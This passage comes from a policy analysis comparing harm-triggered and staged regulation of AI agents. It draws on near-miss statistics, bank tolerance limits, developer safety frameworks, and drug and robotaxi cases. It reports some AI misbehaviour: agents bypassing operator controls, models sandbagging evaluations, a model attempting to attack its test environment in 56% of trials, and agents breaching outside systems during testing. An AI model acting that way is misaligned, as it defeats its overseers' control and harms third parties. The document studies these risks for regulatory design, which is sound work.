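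Records of near misses are of little use if nobody has a duty to act on them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and commercial aircraft had already come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times since October 2021. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. An AI rule based on near misses would therefore need to state how many similar near misses lead to a restriction.

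The third design, a tolerance limit, counts small failures and acts when there are too many. In the system that the Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators, introduced in 1996, a bank's model estimates each day a trading loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should be wrong two or three times. Up to four errors have no consequence. At five, the bank must hold about 13% more capital against its trading risks, and the increase grows with further errors. By chance, an accurate model makes five or more errors in about 11% of years.

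The same arithmetic applies to the agent service. Suppose it makes 10,000 payments a week and normally misdirects two. The following figures treat each error as independent:

| Errors in a week that set off the alarm | False alarms | Chance of catching a rise to nine a week in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | About one every 14 months | 88% |
| 7 | About one every four years | 79% |
| 9 | About one every 81 years | 54% |

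A lower limit catches more real faults but causes more false alarms. Missed faults and false alarms both become more common if errors tend to arrive in clusters. A tolerance limit also misses a slow rise in the error rate if the regulator recalculates the normal rate every year from recent data, because each year's higher rate becomes the new normal.

### Control incidents and control near-misses

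NIST, NSA and CISA have written definitions that could support early-warning triggers for AI agents. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator set. Those measures must serve to define the task's scope or to keep the agents under human oversight. The incident does not have to affect anyone outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

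Both terms cover events that would not count under a harm trigger. If the agent ignores a check the wholesaler set up and tries to pay a forged invoice, that can be a control incident even if the bank blocks the payment. The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. If a monitor stops the agent just before it bypasses the check, that is a control near-miss, which comes two stages before any loss.

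The definitions would need more work before they could serve as legal triggers. The agencies don't say exactly what makes an action "significant", and they leave severity scores for later. A drafter would also have to add failures caused by hostile instructions, which the definition of a control incident leaves out.

The Mitiga executive objects in TechRadar that the practices focus on training and testing and leave out the victims. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He says none of those outside parties was training or testing an agent at the time. He puts the true number of cases above 80, but that is his own tally.

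The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and used its AI reasonably. A court might therefore use them in a lawsuit even if no legislature adopts them.

### Writing the response in advance

Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams proposed a set of responses in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. It describes five ways a developer can restrict a model after release:

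- Restrict particular users. The agent's provider could block a customer that uses it for fraud.
- Limit how often people can use the model. The agent might make only ten payments a day for each business.
- Restrict capabilities or features. The provider could switch off payments but leave email working.
- Prohibit certain uses. Customers might no longer be allowed to use the agent for payroll.
- Shut the model down.

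The list gives drafters several choices between doing nothing and fully withdrawing a model. O'Brien and colleagues note that developers largely can't enforce these corrections on openly published models. They also wrote before agents became common, when limiting a model mostly meant limiting what people could ask it.

*AI Threats to National Security Can Be Countered Through an Incident Regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes making the whole process compulsory for frontier systems. Before release, a developer would have to prepare a "national security case", an argument that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. After an incident, the developer would notify a government agency, which would help change the developer's safety and security procedures. Ortega bases the plan on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Those fields have fewer products than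 AI, and their products change more slowly, so the agency might struggle to keep its knowledge up to date.

The rule should also name who decides. According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), Ted Lieu called it embarrassing that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to restrict Anthropic's models. His AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security issue an order itself. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill Anthropic has sent to members of Congress that would make it harder to halt a model. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The risk would have to be near-term and foreseeable, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, and threaten more than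 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

A judge can protect a developer from a mistaken or politically motivated order. Involving a judge causes delay, although American courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours in urgent cases. For the agent service, a regulator's decision with a quick appeal is probably enough, since a mistaken pause would cause customers some inconvenience.

### Drills and automatic limits

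A written plan can fail in practice, and a drill can reveal this before an emergency. In June 2024 CISA held a four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office in Virginia. SecurityWeek reports that more than 50 experts from government and industry discussed how they would respond to an incident involving an AI system. The exercise tested whether people knew whom to call and what information to share. A discussion can't show whether a shutdown mechanism works, but the agent's provider could test that by actually switching off payments during a quiet hour on a Sunday, with some inconvenience to customers.

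People may also be too slow to respond, however well they practise. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the findings of a May meeting with more than 400 participants ("SI" stands for super intelligence). According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants warned that agent failures might develop faster than human responders could react. NIST plans to revise its main incident response guide and may add a section on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions.

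Software can impose a temporary limit immediately and leave the judgement to people. According to National Law Review, the October practices recommend automatically shutting down the agents involved and pausing similar ones. Before restarting the system, the company should rebuild it from verified copies and check that its strengthened controls would have caught the failure, for instance by replaying the agent's actions.

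Stock exchanges have long used automatic pauses. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7% from the previous day's close, stops again at 13% and ends for the day at 20%. The 7% pause occurred four times in March 2020, and the market reopened each time. China introduced a stricter version in January 2016, with a pause at 5% and closure for the day at 7%. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before the pause, and the regulator abandoned it. An automatic limit that is too sensitive can thus cause the disruption it is meant to contain.

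A limit can also be too broad. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) warns that companies may suspend a whole system unnecessarily if they can't tell how far an incident extends. With good logs, the agent's provider can find the 40 customers whose software has a flaw and leave the other 960 alone.

### Protecting those who report

Most of these measures depend on candid reports. As Hoefer points out, the details that could help other companies prevent the next failure, such as what engineers knew and when, could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Candid reporting can also hurt governments. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days many countries had stopped flights from southern Africa.

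GovAI, a British-American research group, recommends testing "safe harbours", which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. In addition, developers would have stricter duties to report near misses and incidents that occur during training or internal use, preserve specified data and carry out a plan to fix each failure. Independent investigators would examine the serious cases, and regulators would check the fixes and share the lessons with other developers.

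The Super Intelligence Force chose a looser version in November. An unnamed official said that older standards for punishing companies after cyber incidents might be out of date and discourage them from sharing information, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Shorouk News. The 12-month limits on liability could also be extended. In October the Force's chairman, Jay Clayton, had taken a harder line on products that break into websites, saying "if your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

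It remains unclear who would benefit. Geller describes relief for companies that are attacked, CNA mentions providers of critical infrastructure, and LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes relief for AI companies whose models carry out the attacks. Protecting a hospital that reports a break-in encourages it to ask for help, but protecting the developer whose agent broke in also gives that developer less reason to prevent the next break-in.

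Asking agencies to show restraint also wouldn't stop victims from suing. A 2015 law already protects some sharing of information about digital threats, but CNA reported in November that the law was due to expire in December.

Narrower protection seems better for the agent service. If the provider reports a near miss within 24 hours of discovering it, the regulator can't fine it for that near miss or give the report to a plaintiff. The provider still has to compensate anyone it has hurt, and the tightening steps still apply. The protection should end if the provider hides or destroys evidence. Because the deadline runs from discovery, a provider could avoid it by never checking its logs, so the rule must also require providers to look for problems.

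### The agent-service rule, rebuilt

The original rule had a light starting limit and three steps, each taken only after a confirmed harm. The new version starts by letting the agent make payments for no more than 1,000 businesses. The agent can pay up to $5,000 a day for each business, and a person must approve anything above that. A person must also approve any payment to a new bank account and any email that sends files outside the business. The provider keeps every copy of the agent on its own servers, tests the agent's switch and earlier version every three months, and carries $10 million of insurance.

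| What sets it off | Limit | Who acts, and when | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven misdirected payments in a week, or a customer's report of a loss above $10,000 | A person approves every payment | Software, within an hour | After three working days, unless the regulator extends it |
| An event on the always-report list, a second near miss with the same cause within 30 days, or a confirmed harm | The provider switches off the capability involved | The provider, within 24 hours, with a review by the regulator within five working days | The repaired agent passes a replay of the failure |
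| A second event of that kind within a year | No more than 100 businesses | The regulator, within five working days | Six months without another |
| A death, a loss above $10 million, or an agent that the provider can't stop | Full withdrawal, and banks cancel the agent's credentials | The provider and banks, at once, with a review by the regulator within 24 hours | The regulator approves a new release |

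Losses with the same cause now count together, so the $9,000 losses at each of 400 businesses, which the old rule ignored, would count as one harm of $3.6 million. A death leads directly to withdrawal, even if few or no failures came before it.

The wholesaler's $200,000 payment would go to a clerk first. Suppose the clerk is fooled too, and the wholesaler notices the loss three weeks later. Within an hour of the wholesaler's report, every payment starts to require approval, so the response lag falls from 90 days to 21. At two incidents a month, doubling every four months, the lag formula gives between one and two further incidents instead of about eight. Nearly all of the remaining lag is the time the wholesaler takes to notice the loss, and a daily list of payments could shorten it.

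Next come the false alarms. Assume that each approval costs $3 in staff time, that one payment in ten already needs one, and that a business loses $40 for every working day without agent payments. Three working days of extra approvals then cost about $16,000, and three days without payments cost $120,000. If the first step is an alarm for misdirected payments alone, the expected yearly cost of its false alarms is:

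| Errors in a week that set off the alarm | If a person approves every payment | If the provider switches payments off |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $14,000 | $103,000 |
| 7 | $3,800 | $28,000 |
| 9 | $200 | $1,500 |

A milder first step therefore makes an earlier alarm affordable. If errors rise from two to nine a week, the extra loss is at most $35,000 a week. Switching payments off would cost $200,000 a week, so it is not worthwhile for this fault alone. Extra approvals cost $27,000 a week, so even if they prevent the whole loss, they are worthwhile only if at least 77% of alarms are genuine. If such a fault occurs about once a year, roughly 81% of alarms will be genuine with a limit of seven errors, but only about 54% with a limit of six, which is too few to justify the extra approvals.

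The calculation changes if forgers might be able to empty every customer's daily allowance. A business then risks $5,000 a day with the agent and loses $40 a day without it, so switching payments off is worthwhile if the chance of such an attack on a given day is above 0.8%. This is why an agent that enters another company's computers loses the relevant power after one event, while the response to a few misdirected payments is only to bring in the clerks.

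If customers also report ten losses a year that turn out to have another cause, those false alarms cost about $160,000. Routine approvals cost another $156,000 and insurance costs $200,000. With a limit of seven errors, the total is about $520,000 a year, or $520 for each business.

The cap on customers could cost far more. If 50,000 businesses want the service and it would save each of them $30 a week, a cap of 1,000 would cost the other 49,000 about $76 million a year in lost savings. A provider with a good record would have a strong case for raising the cap, and the regulator would need to decide in advance what evidence would justify doing so.

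## How do harm triggers compare with staged rules set before deployment?

The rebuilt rule limits the agent service to 1,000 businesses but sets no condition for adding more. A staged rule sets that condition before the service starts. For example, it might let the provider serve 10,000 businesses once the agent has passed a test with forged invoices and made 300,000 real payments without a confirmed harm. At 10,000 payments a week, those payments would take 30 weeks. Completing them without a confirmed harm would show with 95% confidence that no more than about one payment in 100,000 causes harm, provided that someone would have noticed any harm that occurred.

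Harm triggers and staged rules differ mainly in who has the burden of proof. A harm trigger lets the regulator tighten the limits only after showing that the agent hurt someone. Under a staged rule, the provider must show that the agent is safe enough before loosening the limits, which stay in place while people argue about the evidence.

### How a developer's framework works

Several frontier developers have written staged rules for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) names a dangerous capability, sets a level of it that the company can test for, and lists the safeguards a model at that level needs before release. This is a staged rule with capability triggers, since the test results determine which safeguards are required.

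The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI chose these areas because it could describe a plausible route to severe harm in each, measure progress towards it, and expect the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. The harm also had to be one that people couldn't cause in the same way with the tools of 2021. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A rule that waited for harm on this scale would tighten only after a disaster, whereas the framework accepts that developers may need strong safeguards against "harms that have never been realized."

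A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, and the 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified those safeguards.

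An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls.

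On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. Working with expert testers, Astra had built an attack on a well-protected browser. When someone opened a web page, the attack escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. Astra had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

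OpenAI therefore planned to release Astra with limits. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. Access would then widen through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Everyone else would get a version that refused requests for advanced security work, with monitors that stopped a task if the model seemed to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

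A harm trigger would have imposed none of these limits, because nobody had shown that Astra had hurt anyone.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. Because of the precautions, a significant number of research projects were also still on hold on 18 August.

But OpenAI ran or arranged the tests, interpreted them, and decided that its safeguards were good enough. In one set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve got past the model itself, though OpenAI's other filters may catch them. OpenAI didn't give a minimum refusal rate for release in the announcement.

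It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule in August, because it continued some work on Astra under the new controls instead of halting all development. The company could answer that it hadn't yet confirmed the Critical level, or that the new controls supplied the missing safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI's own management decides such questions.

### How staged rules fail

A company can also rewrite its rule. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, linked capability levels to required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective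 regulation.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, defends the changes. The policy had always said that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But the post admits that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July. One lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

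One careful company pausing alone may not make the public any safer, which is a reasonable argument for dropping the promise. Anthropic also delayed training in November without having promised to. But outsiders can't plan around a pause that depends on the company's judgement at the time. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* quotes the policy director of METR, who worried that without clear thresholds, risk could rise gradually in a "frog-boiling effect."

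Both companies now want rules that would bind their rivals too. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model, and that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause. The same day, Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* (2026). Common Dreams reports that he also wants safety thresholds that companies must meet before they go further.

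For now, developers mostly write their own thresholds. Twenty companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and eight had not done so by December 2025. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer can therefore break the law by breaking its own rules, but it still chooses the thresholds. The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models is slightly stricter, requiring developers that sign it to define at least one level of risk that their current models have not reached and estimate when their models might reach it.

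A staged rule is also only as reliable as its tests, which can overstate or understate a model's abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, which would inflate its score, so the company built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

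The opposite error is more dangerous. A model may do worse in a test than in real use. Researchers call this sandbagging when the model changes its behaviour because it is being tested. A model may also pass by using what Stanovsky and colleagues call shortcuts, patterns in the questions that have little to do with the task. Or it may cheat. OpenAI gave models very hard security tasks in a simulated environment to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of tests. Astra never did, which is encouraging, but a model that recognised the test would have produced the same result.

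Harm can occur before a release rule applies. The breach of Hugging Face, the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal and the false tip to the Philadelphia police all began in companies' own tests. OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehavior by a model rated High only for large-scale internal use. The company admitted in August that it had not monitored every training run and evaluation in which models used tools.

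OpenAI has since added earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages: research in sealed environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The company also thinks frontier models should train without live internet access. It made these changes after the Hugging Face breach, so this staged rule also became stricter partly because of an incident.

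### Drugs and dietary supplements

The United States has used both approaches, one for new drugs and the other for dietary supplements. A company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. A 1994 law lets companies sell a supplement made from ingredients already on the market without proving anything to the FDA. To remove the supplement, the agency must usually show that it poses a "significant or unreasonable risk."

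Ephedra, a herb that contains the stimulant ephedrine, was a test of the second approach. Millions of Americans took it to lose weight or improve athletic performance. By June 1997 the FDA had more than 800 reports of illness and injury, including strokes, heart attacks and deaths, and it proposed a limit on the dose. Congress's auditors agreed that the reports were worrying but found too little evidence for the proposed limit, and the FDA withdrew that part of its proposal in 2000.

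Much of the evidence was in the files of Metabolife, a leading seller, which had told the FDA in 1998 that it had received no reports of harm. In 2002 it handed over records of more than 14,000 customer complaints. RAND, a research institute, reviewed the reports in 2003 and found that most contained too little detail to establish a cause. It identified two deaths, three heart attacks and nine strokes in people who had recently taken ephedra and whose cases had no other explanation that investigators could find.

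The death of Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball player, in February 2003 drew national attention to ephedra. The FDA's ban took effect on 12 April 2004, nearly seven years after the agency first proposed it. By then the FDA had reports of about 155 deaths. Nobody knows how many of them ephedra caused, and the agency did not try to prove that it caused each one. It argued that ephedra raises blood pressure and strains the heart, and that a little short-term weight loss didn't justify the risk. A manufacturer sued and won in 2005, but lost on appeal in 2006.

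An early-warning trigger might have led to action on ephedra sooner. Stephen Bent and colleagues (2003) found that ephedra products made up less than 1% of herbal sales in 2001 but 64% of the bad reactions to herbs reported to American poison centres. Congress fixed part of the reporting problem in 2006 by requiring supplement makers to tell the FDA about serious reactions.

Requiring approval before sale also harms people, although they are harder to identify. American drugs take an average of twelve years to go from the first laboratory tests to approval, according to *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018). During those years, some patients die of diseases that the drug could have treated. Their deaths rarely appear in incident reports, so a regulator faces less criticism for approving a good drug late than for approving a bad one.

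In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, which sped up approvals. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. These estimates depend on how much each drug extended people's lives, and they don't cover the effects of abolishing approval. They do suggest that the earlier delays did more harm than the extra caution prevented.

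Approval doesn't catch everything either. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist, David Graham, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Vioxx may have hurt far more people than ephedra did, despite passing its tests. Even so, powerful drugs would probably do much more damage if companies could sell them untested, as they can with supplements. Trials on a few thousand people can miss a risk that appears among millions, so an approved drug still needs a rule for withdrawing it.

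Chemicals provide a similar comparison. A 1976 American law let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on sale without new tests, and regulators had to prove an unreasonable risk before restricting one. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos after ten years of work. Two years later a court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option. Over four decades the agency restricted only a handful of the existing chemicals. A 2016 reform removed the "least burdensome" test and required the agency to make a safety finding on each new chemical before it goes on sale.

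Under the EU's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, a company can't sell a tonne or more of a chemical a year unless it registers safety data. Companies had until 2018 to register the last of the existing chemicals. The rule puts the burden of proof on sellers, but they don't always meet it. In 2018 German authorities found that about a third of the files they had checked on high-volume chemicals lacked required data, even though the chemicals were on sale.

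### How much to test before release

The drug cases suggest using approval and withdrawal together. Henry and colleagues built a mathematical model of how to combine them with liability.

In the model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. Evidence arrives gradually, with some random error. Before release, the company pays to run tests. After release, evidence keeps arriving at no direct cost, but society loses money while a bad product stays on sale. At every moment, people use all the evidence so far to estimate the probability that the product is good.

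Under the best policy, the company abandons the product if the probability falls to *s*, releases it if the probability rises to *S*, and withdraws it after release if the probability falls to *z*. Henry and colleagues prove that *z* is never below *s* or above *S*. The same evidence can therefore justify continuing to test an unreleased product and continuing to sell a released one.

Some invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Suppose a good product brings society a benefit of 1 a year and a bad one causes a loss of 4, so that releasing it breaks even on average if it has an 80% chance of being good. Society discounts the future by 10% a year, and it takes about ten years of evidence to tell good products from bad ones with 90% accuracy. Solving the model's equations gives these cut-offs:

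| Yearly cost of testing | Abandon at | Release at | Withdraw at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 89% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 81% | 44% |

If tests are cheap, it is worth testing for longer and requiring more certainty before release. The withdrawal cut-off is low because withdrawal in the model is permanent, so withdrawing a good product by mistake loses all its future benefits. The low cut-off means tolerating some expected harm, since a product with a 44% chance of being good loses society about 1.8 a year on average. The calculation also treats harm as a steady yearly loss, so it does not justify waiting to withdraw a product that might cause a sudden catastrophe.

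A company left to itself would skip the tests, release the product at once and never withdraw it, because it earns the same either way. Which tools correct this depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the company:

- If it brings them no benefit, liability is enough. A company that pays for all the damage has the same incentives as society.
- If the benefit is small, the regulator should set the ideal standards for approval and withdrawal and add some liability. Without liability, a company keeps testing doubtful products for too long, because it would share the gains from a good product but not the losses from a bad one.
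- If the benefit is large, the regulator should drop liability and set lenient standards. Otherwise the company gives up too early on products that society would want it to keep testing.

The model also offers some support for triggers that act after release. Suppose a company would withdraw its product at the same point under the threat of either forced withdrawal or liability. The company keeps more profit under the withdrawal rule than under liability, so it has more reason to test. If testing is cheap enough, the company also releases the product later, because a product that starts with stronger evidence is likely to stay on sale longer. However, the model's withdrawal rule responds to all the evidence, including near misses, while a pure harm trigger would ignore much of it.

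The agent service probably belongs in the middle group, because the provider can charge its customers for most of what they gain. A model that helped discover medicines might have large benefits for others, which would favour leniency. But the argument depends on test results being public, the company being able to pay what it owes, and withdrawal working, and all three conditions may fail for frontier models.

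Regulating only after release can also discourage companies from looking for harm. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its dangers, under a regulator that can act only once the product is on sale. The more the company spends on investigation, the less likely the product is to succeed. If the regulator would allow a product whose dangers are unknown, evidence of danger brings the company only fines. If the regulator would ban such a product, the company could avoid the ban by revealing the danger, but in the efficient system the fine then takes all its profit.

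Figueroa and colleagues find that rules which make the regulator's later decisions efficient give the company no reason to investigate early. One remedy is to let the regulator sometimes ban a product without proof of harm, so that a company that stays ignorant risks a ban. A staged rule encourages investigation more directly, because a provider can't get past the first stage without testing its agent.

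A regulator should sometimes promise not to reconsider an approval. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) works out when to do this for activities that are costly to undo and whose effects become clear only after they start.

### California's robotaxis

California combines both approaches for self-driving cars. A company first gets a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test its cars with a safety driver, then a permit to test them without one, and finally a permit to deploy them to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether the company may carry passengers and charge fares.

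Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, went through these stages in San Francisco. In June 2022 the commission let it charge for driverless rides, but only in part of the city, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour and in good weather. On 10 August 2023 the commission allowed paid rides across the city at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet to 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed.

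On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, on 24 October. It said the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety.

The DMV says Cruise did not at first show it the part of the video where the car dragged the woman. An investigation that Cruise commissioned found that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, that connection problems probably kept some regulators from seeing it, and that nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

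The staged permits didn't prevent the injury. The car's software misread an unusual crash, a kind of failure that tests easily miss. But the permits made the response much easier, because the DMV knew which company to order off the road, had the legal power to do it, and didn't have to stop Cruise's rival Waymo. The fleet was also still small, with a few hundred cars in San Francisco. Even so, the DMV depended on Cruise for the evidence, and might have acted within days if the company had described the crash fully.

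The DMV had to ask for a smaller fleet in August because it had no step between doing nothing and suspending a permit. Draft rules it published in April 2025 would let it restrict the number of cars, where they drive, their speed or the weather in which they operate. These restrictions are like the tightening steps for the agent service, but they would apply to a company that had already passed several tests.

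### China's emergency phases

Chinese law splits emergency management into four phases. Authorities first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for danger and issue early warnings, then deal with the emergency and rescue people, and finally rebuild. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* fits developers' safety frameworks into these phases. Capability thresholds are part of prevention, and regular testing is part of early warning. During an emergency, developers would cut off access to the model, and afterwards they would revise their policies. A pure harm trigger covers only the later phases. The paper compares the earlier phases to fire-resistant building codes and the later ones to fire escapes.

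China already makes companies register AI services that can influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before launch. These staged rules mostly address content and information security, so they can be strict and still miss catastrophic risks. The paper recommends adding tests for those risks.

Chinese regulators can also act without waiting for a disaster. In early 2026, companies and local governments rushed to use OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and the central authorities quickly restricted it in government agencies and state-owned companies. They cited data security, and the national cyber-response team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails.

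### The two approaches compared

The table compares a pure harm trigger with a pure staged rule. Real systems usually mix the two, as California's permits do.

| | Harm trigger | Staged rule |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to restrict: 22 days after the Cruise crash, 135 days after the first 737 MAX crash, and nearly seven years after the FDA first proposed limits on ephedra | Limits apply from the first day, but good products arrive later, after about twelve years for an American drug |
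| False alarms | Fewer, because somebody has been hurt, though investigators can blame the wrong cause | More, because a system may fail a test and never have hurt anyone |
| Missed dangers | Harm that nobody reports, that is spread thinly or that is hard to trace, and any catastrophe that comes first | Dangers that the tests don't cover or the model hides, and harm during testing |
| Cost | Falls mainly on victims, unless somebody compensates them | Falls on developers, and on people who would have benefited from earlier release |
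| Evidence needed | Proof of harm and its cause, which the regulator must usually establish | Evidence of safety, which the company must usually supply |
| Ease of evasion | A company can avoid looking for harm or withhold what it knows, as Metabolife did | A company can choose easy tests, or rewrite the rule if it wrote it |
| Reversibility | Depends on withdrawal still working, and can't undo the first harm | Keeps exposure small while withdrawal is easy, but can't restore benefits lost to delay |
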